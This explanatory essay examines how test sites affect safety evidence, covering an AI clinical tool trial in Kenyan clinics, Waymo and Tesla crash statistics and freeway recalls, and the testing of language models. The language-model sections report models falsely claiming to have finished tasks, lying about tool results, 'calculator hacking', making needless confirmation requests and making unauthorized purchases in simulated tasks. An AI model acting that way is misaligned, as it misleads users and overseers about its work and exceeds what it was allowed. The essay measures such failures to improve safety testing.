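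*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave an AI decision-support tool to about half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which visits had involved the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool than among those who didn't. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

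The randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues began four days after that study ended and ran in the same 15 clinics and one more. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

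Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 percent) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 percent), but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95 percent interval, 0.55 to 1.08, ranges from a large benefit to a slight harm.

The raw and adjusted results probably disagree because the clinics supplied different shares of the patients in each group. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients with the tool and 9 percent of those without it. For the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2 percent and 13 percent. If more of the patients with the tool came from clinics where treatment fails more often, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored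 the tool. Even within one chain in one metropolitan area, the mix of sites was enough to reverse a small difference.

### A different outcome at the same sites

The choice of site can't explain why one study reported fewer errors and the other no significant benefit, because both used almost the same clinics and an almost identical tool. The studies differ mainly in what they measured, and their results agree where they measured similar things. The contrast between their headline results therefore doesn't show that independent testing overturned the developer's finding.

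| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' ratings of the records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Higher ratings for diagnosis and treatment plan (odds ratios 1.74 and 1.71) |
| What happened to patients | 3.8% not feeling better after eight days with the tool, 4.3% without; not significant | 2.2% treatment failure with the tool, 2.0% without; not significant after adjustment |

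One possible explanation for the gap between the rows is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. It prompts clinicians to write more, and a doctor who sees only the notes may rate care as better because the record is fuller. The raters also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error.

The second is that care did improve but the trial was too small to show it. Many errors in primary care do no lasting damage, because most patients with a cough get better whatever the clinician prescribes. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2 percent to 1 percent, which would be a large effect for a tool that prevents about one error in seven. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

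The amount of coaching may have mattered too. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3 percent in the first month of the earlier study, before Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues, and that change could be due to chance. In the following seven weeks, errors fell by 12.7 percent. Penda also fixed slow response times during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole difference. A clinic that bought only the software might get a result closer to the first month's.

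### What a strong site can hide

Penda focused strongly on quality before it had AI Consult. It already used a simpler system of automatic reminders, and within a year of that system's introduction, Penda's adherence to clinical guidelines had risen from the national baseline of 40 percent to over 90 percent.

Agweyu and colleagues think Penda's high standards may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. If the tool prevents 23 percent of treatment failures, it would prevent about 5 per thousand patients at Penda, where 2 percent of treatments fail, and about 18 per thousand at a clinic where 8 percent fail.

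Harm is different because it depends on whether staff recognize bad advice, as with the overworked nurses in the earlier example. In the trial, Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. By the end of the earlier study, about 35 percent of visits with the tool began with a red alert. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 15 visits per thousand would have a questionable red alert. If staff act on one in ten of those alerts, bad advice affects one or two patients per thousand. If tired or inexperienced staff act on nine in ten, it affects 13, which could cancel most of the benefit at the weaker clinic.

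Penda's clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only 19.5 percent of the reviewed cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The reviewers thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified, so this independence was a drawback at Penda, where the advice was usually good. It also means the trial provides little evidence about what happens when staff do follow the advice.

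The trial couldn't rule out rare harm even at Penda. Reviewers attributed no serious adverse events to the tool among 4,693 patients, but the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,560, or around 250 patients a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment, for whom a wrong suggestion could be especially dangerous.

Neither study was an external validation by Pinto Neto and Pinho's definition. Penda's staff had spent months adjusting the tool's instructions and alert thresholds to suit their own clinicians, Kenyan guidelines and the tests available in their clinics. A rural public clinic that adopted the tool would be using software that had been neither adjusted nor tested there.

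For clinicians who didn't have the tool, Penda ran it in "shadow mode", in which the model checked each visit and recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. As an inexpensive first step, a developer could do the same at a rural clinic and have doctors review the advice. This would show how often the advice was unsafe there before it could affect any patients. The developer would still have to show the nurses the alerts to learn how often they would follow the advice.

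## Driverless cars and the choice of roads

A company that runs driverless cars decides which roads they may use, and governments count how often people crash on those roads. Researchers can therefore check whether the company picked easy roads. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, which carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

### How a company widens its operating domain

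According to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), Waymo's operating domain in mid-2024 (its permitted roads, weather, speeds and hours) included nearly all roads with speed limits up to 50 miles per hour, except freeways. The domain excluded fog, rain and blowing sand above certain thresholds.

Waymo has usually expanded in stages. Its first driverless fleet in Arizona stayed in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and a later fleet added downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. In San Francisco, most of the first 100,000 miles were in the Sunset, where people crash less often than in the rest of the city, and the busy northeast came last. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* reports that employees and their guests took freeway rides for more than a year before the public could.

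A developer can also narrow the domain in which its cars drive. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (NHTSA, 2026), Waymo told the federal road-safety regulator that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping. As an interim remedy, it tightened its weather limits. That is a sensible precaution, but fewer flooded roads will appear in Waymo's later statistics, so its failure rate could fall even if its cars drive no better.

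### 82 percent fewer injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
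|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's own crash rate varies less from place to place than its rate relative to human drivers, although relative effects often carry over to new places better than absolute rates do. Its crash rate is only about 1.7 times as high in its worst area as in its best, but as a share of the human rate it ranges from 10 percent in San Francisco to 35 percent in Los Angeles. The headline figure of 82 percent therefore depends heavily on where the miles were driven. San Francisco accounted for 30 percent of the miles but about 59 percent of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says it avoided. If Waymo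 expanded mainly in places like Los Angeles, the headline figure would fall even if its cars drove as well as before.

The human rates come from police crash records and government estimates of the miles people drive in the same counties. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than freeways) because it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, since a collision between two human drivers involves two cars whose miles are both in the total.

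Waymo then makes two corrections that raise the human injury rate. Federal researchers estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police, but Waymo has to report all of its own, so it scales up the human figure by about 47 percent. It also adjusts the human rate for which parts of each county its cars use.

By a rough calculation, removing both corrections and using the location adjustments that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 would reduce Waymo's advantage from 90 percent to about 80 percent in San Francisco, and from 65 percent to about 32 percent in Los Angeles. Removing both would be unfair to Waymo, because people do leave crashes unreported. But the Los Angeles result depends more on getting the corrections right than the San Francisco result does. Crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82 percent less frequent, with no correction for underreporting, which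 supports Waymo's case.

### Matching the human rate to Waymo's streets

Chen and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, calculated the location adjustment in four steps:

1. Take the police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on surface streets in 2022, and place each crash on a map.
2. Divide the map into cells that average 1.27 square kilometers.
3. In each cell, divide the number of crashed vehicles by the miles that people drove there.
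4. Average these rates, weighting each cell by the miles that Waymo drove in it.

In symbols, if m is Waymo's mileage in a cell and h is the human crash rate there, the adjusted human rate is

Σ(m × h) / Σm

This is the rate people would have if they spread their driving across the county as Waymo does.

Suppose people in an invented city crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and eight times in the center, and do 80 percent of their driving in the suburbs. They average 3.2 crashes per million miles. A driverless fleet crashes half as often as people in both places but does 60 percent of its driving in the center, so it averages 2.8 and seems only slightly safer. Adjusting the human average to match the fleet's mix of driving raises it to 5.6, which correctly shows that the fleet crashes half as often. If the fleet had stayed in the suburbs, its rate would have been 1, and the unadjusted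 comparison would have exaggerated its advantage.

Something close to the first case happened in San Francisco. Using 21.9 million Waymo miles from three counties, Chen and colleagues found that the adjustment raised the human rate of police-reported crashes there from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. The increase in San Francisco ranged from 10 to 47 percent depending on crash severity, although the 10 percent figure, for fatal crashes, could be due to chance. In the county around Phoenix, the adjustment raised human crash rates by 12 to 20 percent. In Los Angeles, its effect ranged from a 7 percent decrease to a 34 percent increase. An unadjusted comparison would mostly have made Waymo look worse than it was.

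Early on, when Waymo's San Francisco service was concentrated in the Sunset, the adjustment lowered the human crash rate, so an unadjusted comparison would have made Waymo look safer relative to human drivers. The adjustment began to raise the human rate only as the service spread. In Arizona, it raised the rate for police-reported crashes by 1 percent for the fleet that stayed in Chandler, compared with 14 percent for the later fleet. Waymo started on easier streets, as the argument about staged release predicts. Passengers then took it to harder ones, because they choose their trips within the boundary Waymo sets and many want to go to crowded commercial districts.

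The adjustment makes the comparison fairer on the streets Waymo uses. It doesn't predict how Waymo would do on other streets, because it changes the human crash rate to match Waymo's driving and leaves Waymo's rate alone. To forecast what would happen if Waymo replaced all human driving in a county, someone would have to weight Waymo's crash rate in each cell by human miles. Waymo publishes its mileage for each cell, so outsiders could attempt this. They would need much larger cells, since Waymo has had only about 180 injury crashes, and they would have no crash rate to weight in places where Waymo has never driven.

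### Night driving and other cities

Cars in the same cell can also face different risks at different hours. In San Francisco, 40.5 percent of Waymo's miles fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1 percent of human miles in 2016. Adjusting for time of day alone changed the human rate there by −2 to +16 percent.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, later used more detailed traffic data to compare Waymo with human drivers at the same places and times. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the overall average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. People who drove where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the general population. Compared with those drivers, Waymo had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* adds that 53 percent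 of the injury crashes the company avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

Drunk and tired drivers partly explain why human crash rates are so high at night. Including them makes sense when measuring how Waymo changes safety on the roads as they are now. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, but Waymo says no public data on taxis or human ride-hailing would support one across a wide range of crashes. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), similarly objects that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human".

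The differences between cities are larger still. Waymo's researchers studied the 50 most populous American urban areas and found that the rate of fatal crashes on surface streets was 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A company that tested only in Boston and compared itself with the national average would appear to prevent two thirds of fatal crashes even if its cars were no safer than Boston's drivers. If it tested only in Memphis, cars as safe as the local drivers would look three times as dangerous as the average American driver.

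These are human rates, and the same cities may not be difficult for a driverless system. Waymo's injury rate varies much less between its five areas than the human rate does, which is encouraging, but none of those areas gets much snow. Waymo has also driven too few miles to compare fatal crashes.

### From surface streets to freeways

Freeways were the clearest test of whether Waymo's record would carry over to a new kind of road. Human drivers' fatal crash rate is 2.3 times as high on surface streets as on freeways, so freeways might have seemed easier for driverless cars.

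Waymo began offering public freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to its *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on April 11 and 19, 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. Then on May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The report also mentions "other events", so these 13 cases are a minimum.

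Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles, all those with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Its first recall filing with NHTSA, on June 17, listed only planned improvements. Freeway rides resumed on June 25, and by the amended filing of July 2, every affected vehicle that could operate without a driver had new software.

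After the fix, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo updated its software on November 6 so the cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

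That same week, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from operating or testing autonomous vehicles on the state's freeways. A spokesperson told KQED that the repeated incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

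On November 19, Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. As of November 30, the company had no final remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways. A separate recall, also filed on November 19, covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand at intersections. Waymo had already fixed that fault.

### Incidents without crashes

These incidents don't contradict the 82 percent figure, which covers only surface streets. Waymo told regulators that the 11 incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have added to an injury-crash rate even if it had included freeways. This kind of failure still puts construction workers at risk, and the crash rate can stay low for a long time if luck or the workers' quick reactions prevent collisions.

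The incidents also don't show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways. The most useful denominator would be the number of closures its cars encountered. Eleven wrong entries in 10,000 closures would be a failure rate of about 0.1 percent, while 11 in 50 would be 22 percent. People also drive into closed lanes by mistake, and without knowing how often, a regulator can assess the hazard but can't compare Waymo's cars with human drivers.

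Even if a company drove a million freeway miles with no injury crashes, the true injury crash rate could still be as high as about three per million miles, more than four times Waymo's rate on surface streets. Cautious statistical methods such as conservative Bayesian inference can combine those miles with earlier evidence, but someone must first justify treating driving on surface streets as evidence about freeways.

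Twelve of the 13 incidents in the spring happened on two days. Human drivers mostly make separate mistakes, but cars running the same software can all misread the same row of cones. A fleet could therefore drive millions of uneventful miles and then fail many times in one night when it encounters a layout that is new to it. This makes miles driven at a small number of sites weaker evidence of safety than the total suggests.

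It also helps explain how more than a year of employee rides could have failed to prevent the problem. The employees may seldom have encountered overnight roadwork, or may have encountered only layouts that the software could handle. Requiring a minimum number of closures of each type would have been more informative about this hazard than requiring a minimum number of miles.

Waymo twice judged its cars ready for public freeway service, and both times they later entered closed lanes. Its judgment was too favorable on this hazard, whatever the freeway crash rate turns out to be. The freeway record does not establish that Waymo's tests overstated its safety, however, because the company had limited its published comparison to surface streets.

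### Tesla's miles

Tesla sells cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while the owner watches the road and takes over when necessary. Tesla doesn't confine the system to a few cities, and owners decide when to turn it on. They can turn it off before a junction they don't trust it to handle, so its crash rate covers only the miles they chose to use it for. That rate also reflects the combined performance of the software and the supervising human.

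Such a system can appear to reduce crashes just because of where people use it. Suppose surface streets have 2.3 times as many crashes per mile as freeways for all drivers, and ordinary drivers do 30 percent of their miles on freeways. If 90 percent of the miles driven with an assistance system are on freeways, those miles will have about 41 percent fewer crashes per mile than the average driver's, even if the system makes no difference to safety.

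Tesla tries to separate highways from other roads, but the national crash data it uses don't make that distinction in a comparable way. It therefore measures how crash rates differ between the two when people drive Teslas manually, then applies the same proportions to the US average. This assumes that Tesla owners and other Americans split their driving between highways and other roads in the same way. If manually driven Teslas do a larger share of their miles on highways than the average car does, the method overestimates the human crash rate on both kinds of road, which makes the system look safer than it is. If the share is smaller, the error is in the opposite direction.

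Outside critics have raised other problems. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, examines claims such as "7x fewer minor collisions" and concludes that none of them holds up. He notes, for example, that the average American car in the comparison is more than 12 years old. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation that drew on interviews with 11 traffic-safety researchers, and says that Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. In June 2026 two senators asked the federal regulator to investigate, complaining that Tesla mixed different kinds of crash in its comparisons, compared new cars with the whole national fleet, and relied on incomplete crash data (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

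The objection about new cars also applies to Waymo, since the human rates it is compared with include old cars, but the effect seems to be small. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models.

Independent researchers have been more positive about Waymo's methods, although some of their praise appears on Waymo's own website. David Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety commends the company there for publishing detailed crash and mileage data. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, welcomes the move from national averages to comparisons that account for place and time. Neither comment answers Zipper's objection about equivalent trips.

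Comparing the two companies' figures is more likely to mislead than reading either alone, because they count different events on different roads, and Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, has a human ready to intervene. Fortune (2026) reports Tesla's claim of one crash for every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025. Waymo's injury rate works out to one injury crash every 1.5 million miles, but this does not mean that Autopilot is four times as safe.

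If Tesla published crashes and miles by place, road type and hour, with the system on and off, researchers could compare crash rates with and without it on the same roads at the same hours. Owners who take over just before a difficult stretch would still skew the comparison. To address this, Tesla would need to randomize when the system is available, or at least count every crash on a trip that began with it switched on.

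## Test prompts and real use of language models

For a language model, a site consists of the conversation so far, the instructions added by the company running the product, and the files and tools the model can use. Changing any of these can change the failure rate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for that model, describes simulated office tasks that OpenAI made deliberately tricky. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase, in 18.8 percent of them. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0 percent. The same instructions made little difference to Astra, whose rate fell from 3.4 to 3.0 percent.

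Safety tests for language models are often much harsher than ordinary use, because a chatbot developer can write a difficult prompt in a minute or copy one from a conversation that went badly. A driverless-car company, by contrast, has to wait for its cars to meet a difficult road.

### Prompts that made earlier models fail

OpenAI builds its main tests of forbidden content from real ChatGPT conversations that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 broke the company's harassment rules on 17.8 percent of these "challenging prompts", and estimates that it did so in about 0.056 percent of ordinary turns (a turn is one response from the model). The first rate is more than 300 times the second. OpenAI warns that error rates on the challenging prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

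A harsh test can still miss failures that matter. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared OpenAI's results on challenging prompts with failure rates in real ChatGPT use in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Kind of failure | Models compared | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 turns in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | 11.7%, then 15.9% | 11.4, then 38.0 |
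| Help with violent wrongdoing | GPT-5, then GPT-5.1 | 1.8%, then 4.1% | 35.2, then 19.7 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | 7.7%, then 0% | 13.2, then 11.4 |
| Extremism | GPT-5.2, then GPT-5.4 | 0%, then 0% | 0.8, then 4.6 |

Neither model failed on the challenging prompts about extremism, but the failure rate in real use rose more than fivefold with the newer model. The older model's rate probably reflects only a couple of cases, so the size of the increase is uncertain. On violent wrongdoing, the newer model did worse in the test but better in real use.

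The four most common failures in GPT-5.4's real conversations had no challenging-prompt score. These were making up facts, falsely claiming to have finished a task, hiding uncertainty, and lying about what a tool had found. They account for about 72 percent of the failures Williams and colleagues counted, while the nine categories with a score account for 19 percent.

One reason for such gaps is that prompts collected from old failures mostly capture the weaknesses of old models. GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Earlier models didn't do this, so nobody could have collected examples from them. OpenAI's test of factual errors has a different gap. It uses conversations in which users reported a mistake, and users can report only the mistakes they notice, so the test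 probably contains too few convincing falsehoods.

### Four versions of the same question

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as its difficulty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The researchers, who work at Google, also chose prompts that had caused failures. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts and at least three of four people solved it. They then wrote variants that changed names, word order or details of the picture. The final test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four.

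Each model tried every prompt six times. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would be right on all four versions of a task, four times each. If c is the number of correct answers in six attempts at one prompt, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

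where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This equals 1 if all six answers were right, one third if five were right, and zero if three or fewer were right. Multiplying the results for the four prompts gives the score for the family. On this stricter measure, the five best models averaged 85.8 percent.

If errors were random, a model that was right 97 percent of the time would make no mistakes in 16 attempts only about 60 percent of the time. The actual score is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. In one family of prompts about spatial reasoning, the 18 models failed one version in 78 of 108 attempts (72 percent) and the other three versions in 11 of 324 (3 percent). A developer who tested just one version could have reported either figure.

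Both figures, about 97 and 86 percent, come from the same answers, so the drop is not a gap between testing and real use. The lower figure is more relevant to someone who plans to run a model repeatedly without checking its work. Neither is an estimate of the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts that models had failed. Most of the 18 models came out after that selection, so the prompts may also have been harder for the models the researchers used to choose them than for the newer ones.

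### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users can draw its test prompts from what those users type, without having to write down an operational profile. Williams and colleagues call their version of this *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep the conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
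2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the method for counting each one, and use the simulated rates as forecasts.
5. After release, count the same failures in real conversations and compare them with the forecasts.

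The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, help with self-harm, and encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as making up facts or claiming to work in the background. An AI grader labeled the model's final response in each conversation. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

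The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team filed forecasts on March 6, before release, then improved its method and filed new ones on April 20, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real failure rates until the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a large change in the failure rate would be for better or worse. In the categories that also had challenging-prompt scores, the real failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

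The simulation was less impressive at predicting the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which measures differences as ratios. But made-up facts are about 70 times as common as extremism, and any method that gets such large differences roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

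| Kind of failure, per 100,000 turns | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had planned a formal test of the simulation's forecasts against the assumption that rates would stay the same. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This offers limited reassurance because a developer doesn't know before release which rates will change. The simulation predicted a sharp fall in calculator hacking, but the rate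 tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

The researchers also turned the challenging-prompt scores into forecasts, using the relationship between those scores and real failure rates for earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these forecasts in 6 of 9 categories, and its overall advantage was barely significant (p = 0.047). That result includes corrections the team made after seeing the real rates. The simulation forecasts filed before release had a smaller advantage, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

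The GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low in 12 categories, too high in 7 and right in 1. They add up to about 1,222 failures per 100,000 turns, compared with 1,444 in real use. For forbidden and harmful content alone, the forecasts were 29 percent too low. So even with randomly drawn conversations, OpenAI's test made this model look somewhat safer than it was. One release isn't enough to show that such tests generally overstate safety.

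### An imperfect copy of ChatGPT

A forecast can be wrong because people start having different conversations or because the test conditions differ from those in the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. This gave them three rates for each kind of failure:

- A, the forecast, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from GPT-5.2's conversations;
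- B, the rate when GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own conversations in the simulation;
- C, GPT-5.4's rate in real use.

The size of the forecast error is then

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A/B is the error from using the older conversations, since the model and the test conditions are the same in both. B/C is the error from the test conditions, since the model and the mix of conversations are the same. If one ratio is 2 and the other is one half, the errors cancel and the forecast will be right by accident.

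The test conditions caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. In terms of sites, they had chosen roughly the right users but tested a different system from the one those users had. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing a diagnostic model on a random sample of its patients but with a record system other than the one it uses.

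OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the typical error from test conditions fell to a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could no longer fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. In April it estimated that GPT-5.5 would break the harassment rules about 56 times per 100,000 turns. In June it estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it tested both the same way. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the change in method. To show that its forecasts are reliable, OpenAI would need to keep its method fixed long enough to compare them with what happens.

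### The conversations left out

Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use by OpenAI employees. They also left out the coding agent Codex; ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy for their staff; and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products.

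These exclusions introduce a new form of site selection if someone applies the results to all use of the model. The excluded conversations had no chance of entering the test, so Allcott's condition of external overlap may not hold. The researchers say only that their estimates are most representative of the kinds of conversation they sampled.

Comparing the forecasts with real use can't reveal this bias, because the researchers measured real use in the same limited set of conversations. If the excluded conversations made up half of all use and failed three times as often as the included ones, the true failure rate would be double the measured one, but the forecasts would look just as accurate.

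The bias could go in either direction. People may use temporary chats for requests they don't want on record, so failures could be more common there. Employees using ChatGPT at work probably ask for less sexual or hateful content than other users. Conversations with pictures may be more error-prone. In Humanity's First Exam, 73 percent of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent on the strict measure for text-only tasks but 64 to 89 percent on tasks with a picture. Some image errors are harmless, such as miscounting mugs, but misreading a medicine label might cause harm.

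Simulated deployment is also likely to miss rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, such a failure could happen almost 5,000 times daily, so developers still need adversarial prompts to find rare and serious failures.

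### Public conversations for outside researchers

Outside researchers, who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat offered free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their chats published. No developer picked these prompts to suit a new model, but the users were self-selected and may have avoided private subjects.

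In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of five newer OpenAI models and compared the results with real use in 19 categories. The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions this accurate can separate common failures from rare ones, but a buyer could not use them to determine whether a model fails once in 1,000 turns or once in 5,000. In a similar comparison, Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

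WildChat was much less accurate for six categories of failure that mostly arise when a model uses tools or works through long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained no more than two user messages, so they offered few opportunities for such failures.

Public conversations may be more useful for comparing models than for predicting failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios meant to provoke serious misbehavior. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order. Ordinary prompts and deliberately provocative ones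 can apparently produce similar rankings even when the failure rates are very different.

Another explanation, according to Sheahan and Carroll, is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as excessive compliance, that appear in ordinary chats too. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. Using a different judge barely changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

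### Questionnaires and agents

Many published safety tests work like questionnaires. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do or which action is right. One test tells a model that it is babysitting and has it choose between exposing the child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers say little about what the same model will do as an agent, for four reasons:

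- A questionnaire states the morally important facts. An agent may have to find them among hundreds of emails, chats and files.
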